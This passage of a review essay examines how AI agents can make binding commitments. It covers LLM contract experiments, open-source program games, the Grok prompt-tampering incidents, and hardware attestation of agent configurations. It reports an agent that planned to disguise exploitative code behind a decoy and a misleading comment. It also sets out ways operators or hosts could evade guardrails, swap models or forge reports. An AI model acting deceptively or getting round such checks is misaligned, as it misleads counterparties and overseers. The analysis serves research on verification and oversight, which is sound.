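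Reputation worked poorly, and worse when agents had more information. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. As in the conquest game, a good record seems to have helped an agent very little.

Most of the contracts the agents proposed were sound. In the Public Goods game, 94% of them made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In the trust game, the rate was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. Contracts for the trust game probably need more care because the second player gains 10 points by keeping the returns, so the contract has to shift at least that many points. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, since only one could take effect.

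Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than the results for a single model in a single game.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Those contracts consisted of one number for each possible move, so nobody had to interpret them. Most agreements between firms are in ordinary language, and somebody has to decide later what they cover. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared numerical contracts with ones written in ordinary language.

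In their game, two players cross a four-by-four board, and each step uses one chip of the square's color. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing. The players can promise to supply chips for each other's later steps but can refuse when the time comes. A player whose own route is already clear has little reason to supply them. Without contracts, the refusal rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

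Before the first move, the players could negotiate a contract of one of three kinds:

- *A code contract* lists squares and names the player who pays for each. When a player steps on a listed square, the software transfers the chip. A player who has promised a chip and no longer has one scores 0.
- *A natural-language contract* is simply the record of the negotiation. At each move, a judge model (Qwen3-235B) rereads that record and decides whether the agreement covers the step. If it does, the software transfers the chip.
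- *A points contract* obliges a player who reaches the goal to give the other up to 20 points.

On 20 of the boards, neither player could finish without the other's chips. Both players reached the goal in 61% of these games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with a natural-language contract, which was also enforced.

Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 steps that the judge approved, which suggests that it rarely misread the agreements. That check would not reveal steps that the judge wrongly refused. The two players together needed help with four squares per game, but both kinds of agreement covered only about 2.6, so the players had to arrange the rest as they went along.

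Agents with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4 further deals per game and accepted 0.7, while agents with code contracts proposed 3.0 and accepted 1.4. When agents with natural-language contracts turned down a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases, compared with 74% under code contracts. They apparently treated a loose agreement as if it settled everything. The list of squares in a code contract may have made it easier to see what the contract left out.

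A code contract helped most when the partner was unreliable. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the same 20 boards. With Qwen3-30B as its partner and no contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. A code contract raised these scores to 54.0 and 48.5. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, the contract lowered GPT-4.1's average from about 70 points to about 60. Without it, the two models had already earned at least 130 of a possible 140 points between them, so a contract could add at most 10.

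The points contract shows that what the software enforces matters. A leftover chip is worth 5 points, so a player who will receive more than 5 points when its partner finishes gains by giving up a chip for the partner's last step. But the contract enforced only the final transfer of points and left the player free to refuse the chip. Across all boards, the refusal rate fell only from 32% to 30%, and the share of games in which both players finished rose only from 60% to 62%.

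The models in this experiment were small or somewhat old, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each kind of contract. Newer models might notice the gaps in a loosely worded agreement, which could shrink the advantage of code over words. The protection against an unreliable partner does not depend on the agents' skill in the same way.

### Contracts that agents declined or misused

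Agents signed 86% of the contracts on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 signed 67%, including only 54% of the code contracts. Wyse and colleagues had told the agents to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit, so a player who could finish alone had good reason to decline. Both players could finish alone on a quarter of the 80 boards, and only one could on half the boards. Haiku also kept nearly all its promises without a contract, so its signature mattered less to its partner.

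The more surprising error was that stronger players signed contracts that asked for too little. On boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded something in return, but about half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares.

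Points contracts on the same boards were much more one-sided, and in 39% of cases only one player was due to receive anything. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, the stronger player first demanded all 20 points that its partner would earn for finishing, then settled for 18 and promised nothing in return. An agent may bargain hard over points but give away a similar advantage when the terms concern squares on a map.

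Drafting errors are another danger. In a published transcript of a negotiation over a code contract, a GPT-4.1 agent offered a red chip for a blue square, and later for the green goal square. Its partner noticed both mistakes before they signed. Otherwise, the software would have carried out the contract as written.

Some agents signed contracts that hurt them. In the three-player Public Goods game run by Tewolde and colleagues, each player gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. A contract only moves points between players, so some of the others' gains came from Claude. Results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

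In some games, GPT-4o identified delegating to the mediator as its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This defeats the purpose of a mediator, which works by making conduct predictable, although unpredictability can help in a contest.

### When an agent hears that the other side has committed

A commitment is meant to change what the other side does, but the change can be unwelcome. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. In each, two parties independently choose between two actions, with payoffs from one of six simple games. The experimenters added a description of a mechanism to the prompt, such as an exchange of non-binding messages or a binding contract, and tested six models.

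These contracts existed only as text in the prompt, and nothing enforced them. The experiment therefore tests how a model responds to being told about a commitment, not how well enforcement works.

Across all the scenarios, models reached the outcome with the highest total welfare in 62% of cases without a mechanism. Contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, partly because they made outcomes worse in the games of chicken, where crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight when told the other party would swerve.

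Driving straight makes sense against a driver who really is committed to swerving. The crashes happened because both players reasoned this way and no contract bound either of them. A contract binding both would have prevented the crash, while a contract binding only one driver would have given the other the advantage. Anyone who commits to giving way should therefore make sure the other side is bound as well.

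The higher crash rate with contracts also suggests that the word "binding" made the models more likely to act as if a promise would be kept. They exploited a promise to swerve more often when the prompt described the promise as a contract than when it described an exchange of messages.

The largest improvement, 31 points, came from a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player but, unlike the mediators described earlier, did not act for anyone. Tewolde and colleagues left such recommendations out of their comparison because defecting in a social dilemma still gives a player a higher payoff, whatever the mediator recommends. A recommendation helps in scenarios where the parties only need to make matching choices. It changes no incentive in those built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so any improvement there must come from the models' willingness to follow advice, which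 a counterparty would be unwise to treat as a commitment.

### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and then chooses a move. The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Game theorists call this pair of programs a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by being the only one to switch.

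This program is very fragile, since two players who choose different names for the same variable will defect against each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to write more tolerant versions, which search the other program for signs of similarity. In each of ten matches, two copies of the model independently wrote programs that played 20 rounds against each other. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Because the experimenters asked for programs of this type, the result shows that a model can write them but doesn't show whether it would choose to.

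In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi-K2 each wrote a program that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or of a game in which players collect colored coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color. Each agent then read its opponent's program, looked at the results and wrote a new program, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, others were told to do so cooperatively, and a third group was allowed to deceive.

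The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's previous program, and only they wrote misleading code with any frequency, but they did not score much more than their opponents.

One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the coin game always followed the same greedy rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next step, and to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and a comment calling the code a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it wrote predicts the opponent's step openly, without the decoy or the comment. A more careful model could presumably have carried out the plan.

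Shared code is useful only to a party that can understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can by giving them 239 human-written programs and asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the experimenters removed comments and class names that hinted at the strategy. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict. Current models can probably do better, but these programs came from a public library, and an opponent could deliberately make its code harder to read.

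The rules of an open-source game bind the submitted program, not the model that wrote it. Nobody can change the program once a match begins, so its response to any given opponent is fixed. But the model can replace a cooperative program with a treacherous one before the next match, and the opposing agent will have seen only the earlier program when it writes its own.

A program can protect its author against such a switch by reading the opponent's current code during the match. The Kimi-K2 agents' programs did this most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Those programs relied on repetition within the match rather than on reading the opponent's code, which is the one advantage open-source games have over ordinary ones.

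### The enforcement that the experimenters supplied

In every experiment with enforcement, the experimenters guaranteed it, so these studies show that agents can use commitment devices but not that they can create them. The agents negotiated terms, voted on them and wrote programs, but they never had to find someone to hold the money, prove what had happened or collect a debt. No operator could shut an agent down or leave with the winnings before paying. The software also had access to every move, so nobody could dispute whether a player had defected.

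Agents often breached the catering contracts, which nobody enforced. Enforcement can deter cheating even when it isn't certain. In the contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 point and owes the other player 2. If the other player collects the debt with probability *q*, the defector loses 2*q* points on average, so the contract deters a selfish player only when *q* is above one half. If the defector owed 10 points instead, any probability above one in ten would be enough.

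Larger payments create other problems. A player who has only 3 points can't pay 10, so the threat isn't credible unless someone holds a deposit. A larger payment also does more harm when the enforcer makes a mistake. If the enforcer wrongly fines an honest player one time in 20, a payment of 10 means that player loses an average of half a point per game, which is half of what it gains when both players cooperate instead of defecting.

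Shared code has a similar gap outside the laboratory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran exactly the programs that the agents had submitted, but a firm that receives another firm's code would need proof that the other firm is running that code and can't replace it halfway through the deal.

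## What another party can check about an agent's configuration

A counterparty who wants to rely on an agent's instructions has to find out what they are and whether they are in force. The operator can publish them, or it can use special hardware or an outside witness to prove what is running.

### Published system prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok after somebody changed one without permission. On May 14, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change. xAI also admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented",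 according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier incident, in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

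xAI promised to post its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. The published record soon turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found no such line in the history of published prompts, and pointed out that xAI updated the collection by hand. In a snapshot from autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave September 2 as the date of the last update. A reader could not tell whether xAI had left the prompts alone since then or had just not posted the changes.

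Anthropic publishes only some of the prompts for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises the company for keeping older versions online but notes that it leaves out the prompts for its Claude Code and Claude Cowork agents. The prompts published for Claude 4 in 2025 also lacked the tool instructions, which Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, had to get from a leak.

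Both companies are exceptions among the eight AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The other six published no system prompts for their leading models. The same page quotes the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That may help regulators, but it does not help a buyer dealing with a particular shop's agent, because the shop writes its own prompt. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to agents that firms build through its API.

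A published prompt is therefore the operator's statement about which prompt is in use. The public can hold the operator to it, and an operator that values its reputation may hesitate to depart from it. But in the Grok cases, a counterparty could not have learned from the published text what was running that day, and xAI itself seems to have learned of the May change only after the bot misbehaved.

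### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the operator's word with a signed report from the hardware. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The common function SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same one. Changing one word changes the string completely:

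| Text | First eight characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3 |

Suppose that the seller with the $80 floor wants to prove to a buyer that the floor is in its agent's instructions. It could proceed as follows:

1. The seller puts the system prompt, the list of tools, the model's identifier and the program that uses them into one file, and gives the buyer a copy.
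2. It loads the file into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents the seller cannot read or alter from outside. As the file loads, the hardware computes its hash, which engineers call a measurement.
3. The buyer sends an offer together with a random number. The agent replies, and the program asks the hardware for a report. This contains the measurement and a hash of the offer, the random number and the reply. The hardware signs it with a key that the seller can't extract.
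4. The buyer checks the signature against a public key from the hardware maker or cloud company. It then hashes its own copy of the file and the messages, and compares the results with the report.

If the seller has changed $80 to $70 in the prompt, the measurements will not match. The random number prevents the seller from sending a report made when the prompt still contained $80.

The buyer needs the prompt file as well as its hash, because the hash can show that the prompt is the same as yesterday's but doesn't reveal its contents. A seller who wants the buyer to see its price floor may still want to hide other parts of the prompt, such as how far the agent may concede on delivery. The seller could then ask an auditor whom the buyer trusts to read the file and confirm the price floor.

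The hash also covers only the model's name. It fixes which model the seller's program requests, but if the model runs on another company's servers, that company could answer with a different one or add its own text to the prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's published collection includes passages that the company inserts before the prompts of Grok models it serves through its API. A hash of the seller's file would not cover those passages.

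### A proof that a guardrail ran

The clearest test of attestation with a working agent covers much less than the whole configuration. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) wanted to let a developer prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail without revealing the agent. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages and tool calls.

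One implementation put the guardrail in a public wrapper program and loaded it into protected hardware rented from Amazon. The hardware recorded a cryptographic hash of the wrapper, which then loaded the developer's private agent. All traffic between the agent and its model, GPT-5.1, had to go through the wrapper. A user who receives an attested answer can therefore verify that this exact guardrail handled it, but learns nothing about the agent's prompt.

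Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed report 100 times, and the agent's response 100 times. The user's check detected every change.

Running the guardrail in protected memory slowed the agent by 34% on average. Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. Renting a machine with enough protected memory for the whole guardrail cost $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary machine that could run the same agent cost $0.0104. The delay and expense would hardly matter in a negotiation over anything valuable.

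Jin and colleagues warn that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". A guardrail can run correctly and still make mistakes. The one they used for harmful content caught only 54% of unsafe material. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent to evade it. If the wrapper has a security flaw, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail.

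In the demonstration, when the agent itself decided to attest an answer, the report included the answer but not the question. This omission matters more for promises than for safety, because a seller could later claim that its signed "Yes, I accept" answered a different offer. The general design allows a report to include both, and any report used for an agreement should do so.

The same design would suit the $80 floor. The seller could publish a short rule that blocks any acceptance below $80, have the hardware measure it, and keep the rest of its bargaining strategy private. A numerical rule is also much harder to get around than a model's judgment of what counts as harmful. But nobody seems to have tested attestation in a negotiation.

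### What other systems fix

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that hosts, the people who run an agent's software, can forge its messages. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Its system, VET, starts with an identity document that lists the agent's model, its tools and the method for checking each one. The hash of this document serves as the agent's identity.

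VET uses web proofs to prove that a reply came from the named model. The host and an independent notary jointly hold the encrypted connection to the model provider, so neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a record of the session without being able to read it, and the host can reveal parts of the record while keeping its passwords and private prompts hidden. The provider doesn't have to change anything. The first message typically took 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. By the 32nd, messages took about two to seven times as long as a direct call, because each request repeats the whole conversation.

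VET proves that the model produced a message, but not that the host has shown every message the model produced. The host can withhold a reply, delay it or present an old proof again. It could also ask the model the same question ten times and reveal only the answer it liked. If an agent honors a promise in nine runs out of ten, a host that wants to break the promise can rerun the agent until it gets a run that does.

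Locking an agent's tool list limits what it can do, since tools determine which actions are possible, while the conversation determines which of them the agent chooses (Zhou, 2026, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*). Zhou proposes giving each agent a certificate that contains a hash of its full tool list, including versions, permissions and, where available, the tools' source code. The agent can use its credentials only while its current list has the same hash, which new memories and messages don't change. If an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser from a plugin store, it can't use its credentials until a person or organization with authority approves the change.

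The certificate also names the model. A verifier can check this without special hardware by rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers. If an agent secretly uses another model for a share ε of its requests, and a check on such a request always exposes it, the agent passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. After 100 clean checks, ε could still be about 3%, since an agent with that share would pass them all with probability (0.97)^100 ≈ 0.05. Such spot checks give little evidence about any one decision, because an operator who switched models only for the largest deal would almost certainly pass.

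*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the system with the widest coverage, which runs on processors and graphics chips with protected memory. Omega measures the agent's code, its prompts, the model and any fine-tuned additions to the model, and combines these measurements into one attested identity. Software outside the agent checks each action against a written policy and records it in a log that reveals later tampering. Omega has to run the model itself to measure it. An operator can arrange this with downloadable weights, but needs the provider's help if it rents the model through an API.

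| System | Model | Prompt | Tools | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The service that the wrapper calls | Private and unmeasured | Calls pass through the guardrail | Signed hash of each attested answer |
| VET | Replies from the named model, if its provider is honest | Visible only as far as the host reveals it | Replies from the named services | Proofs of the steps that the host discloses |
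| Zhou's certificates | Named, with separate checks | Not part of the tool hash | Hash of the full list | Signed, linked log |
| Omega | Hash of the weights | Hash | Policy on every use | Log that reveals tampering |

None of the four protects a counterparty in every respect, and they differ in whom the counterparty has to trust. VET assumes that the model provider is honest but that the host may not be. Omega is designed mainly to protect users and agent developers from the cloud company, and it assumes that nobody physically attacks the chips.

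### What commercial services offer

A buyer can't yet get most of these proofs from the companies that supply the leading models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22, 2026. Google and Amazon both rented out protected hardware, but neither offered attested replies through its model API. Ansari found no documentation of attested replies from Anthropic or OpenAI. Ansari expects that adapting existing hardware could take two to three years and attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists.

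No company issued a certificate showing which input and model weights produced an output. Purely mathematical proofs of this, which need no trusted hardware, were even further from practical use. Grigor and colleagues cite a time of about 15 seconds per output for such a proof on a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. When a customer sends that reasoning back in a later request, the company can use the signature to confirm that its own model wrote it. An outsider can't use the signature to check what the customer's agent was told to do.

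Ansari rated 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control deployed models as available in some commercial form. But this assessment assumes that the firm deploying the model cooperates, and that firm is the one a counterparty worries will break its promise.

Open-source tools have a similar gap. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* examined several public tools for managing agents and found none that let one organization check the model, tools and prompt of another's agent. Their own package allows this check. The calling organization certifies an approved configuration, each request carries a report of what is running, and the receiving organization compares the two.

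In a simulation with five mostly small or older models, checking the prompt's hash stopped every attack that replaced an agent's instructions. Without the check, the system stopped only 27% of these attacks, and only because the model refused. The check also stopped every attempt to substitute another model, none of which the system caught without it.

These results concern an intruder who tampers with an agent. ATI gives a counterparty much less protection from the agent's operator. The calling organization decides which prompt to approve, so it can approve a new one at any time. Its computer also produces the report of what is running, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system can't detect a false report from a compromised host. A seller could report the $80 prompt and run the $70 one. Preventing that requires a report signed by hardware the seller doesn't control.

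With effort, an operator can currently prove a lot about its agent's configuration. It can run its scaffold in rented protected hardware, as Jin and colleagues did, and either call an outside model or run a downloadable one in the same environment. But a counterparty who meets an agent online will usually have none of this evidence.

### From a locked configuration to a binding commitment

Even if the hardware works perfectly and the buyer has verified the prompt, the tools and the weights, the seller's promise can fail in several ways.

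A hash shows that an instruction is in the prompt, but the model might not follow it, because models sometimes drift from instructions even when they are still in the input. The hash also doesn't cover the buyer's messages, search results and stored notes, which change after the hardware has measured the prompt file.

A hash of a fine-tuned model's weights proves only that the seller hasn't swapped the model, so the buyer would also have to test how the model behaves. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work on attestable audits, which prove that the model a user is talking to has passed a given set of safety tests. A similar audit could test whether a model keeps its promises, although the results would be little evidence of how it behaves in situations the tests left out.

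The operator can also switch the agent off, and neither VET nor Omega claims to prevent this. Switching it off would break a promise to deliver goods tomorrow or to match a competitor's price cut, but not a promise never to sell below $80. Attestation alone therefore supports promises to refrain from an action better than promises to take one. It also does little to support threats, since an operator who regrets a threat can switch the agent off before it acts.

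An attested agent's promise not to do something doesn't stop its operator from doing it another way. If the agent refuses an offer of $75, a second agent or a human salesperson can still accept it. The seller can prevent this only by giving the attested program sole control of whatever it has promised to protect. That is feasible for a digital asset if the program alone holds the key needed to transfer it, but much harder for a physical object such as a chair in the seller's warehouse.

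The operator may be able to update the program after the hardware signs an attestation report, which describes only what was running at that moment. A buyer who asks for a new report before each step will notice a change, which helps while the buyer can still walk away. After the buyer has paid, a mismatch only reveals that the seller has changed its mind. Attestation reveals the change but doesn't penalize it, so it doesn't by itself meet the definition of a commitment.

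The measured program could contain a rule about its own updates, such as a 30-day delay before any change takes effect. The buyer could read that rule and plan around it, but would also need to check that no other key lets the seller skip the delay, and that the program erases or locks its data if someone replaces it.

Partial proof can still change a counterparty's decision. In the first section's game of chicken, B did better by going straight when it saw only a 40 percent chance that the operator would leave A's agent alone. If attestation raised that chance to 70 percent, the overall chance that A goes straight would rise from 29 to about 50 percent, and B should swerve. Complete certainty about the operator would raise the overall chance only to 72 percent, because B would still have other doubts about the agent.

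A surrogate goal needs stronger proof, because even slight doubt could lead the threatener to return to harmful threats. The scaffold version with three separate calls is easier to verify than a fine-tuned one because its program is short and readable. If Bob ran it in protected hardware, Alice could check that it translated her threat before the model decided. She would still have to make sure that Bob couldn't bypass the agent and refuse her himself.

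### Removing an action and forbidding it

Attestation can verify either a locked prompt instructing the model not to sell below $80 or a locked tool that makes such a sale impossible. The buyer learns much more from verifying the tool, because a few lines of code are enough to work out what will happen to an offer of $75. With the prompt, the buyer can only estimate how often the model will follow the instruction.

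But the limit has to cover the right action. In one test, Nguyen and Husain had an agent ask another organization to change its records. When the system checked only identity and configuration, it stopped 16% of these requests. A rule in the code that blocked such changes raised this to 71%. Another rule, against processing the same transaction twice, raised the share stopped from 15% to 75%.

The rates are approximate because a panel of language models judged whether each attack had succeeded. Neither rule reached 100%, because each applied only to calls that matched it. The second rule, for example, searched for a transaction number, which some models left out. Other rules can fail in the same way. A seller's tool that rejects prices below $80 would allow a sale at $80 with a $10 voucher, unless the rule also covered vouchers.

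A tool list can have the same kind of gap. In Zhou's scheme, the hash of a tool with public source code covers the code itself. For a closed tool, it covers only the public description, such as the name, version and request format, so the supplier could change how the tool works behind that description without changing the hash. An agent with a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, may also be able to use it to get around the limits of a narrower tool.

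Removing tools is most convincing when the agent has few left and each does one simple thing. An agent that can only quote prices and complete sales at $80 or more is easy to check, but its ability to negotiate is limited. An operator that wants its agent to handle more unforeseen situations has to leave more to the prompt.

Limits of this kind can also only prevent actions. Removing the tool for canceling orders stops the agent from canceling, but it doesn't ensure that the goods are shipped. An agent's promise to do something is equally firm only if ordinary code performs the action when the condition is met, or if an enforceable contract makes the operator pay when the action isn't performed.
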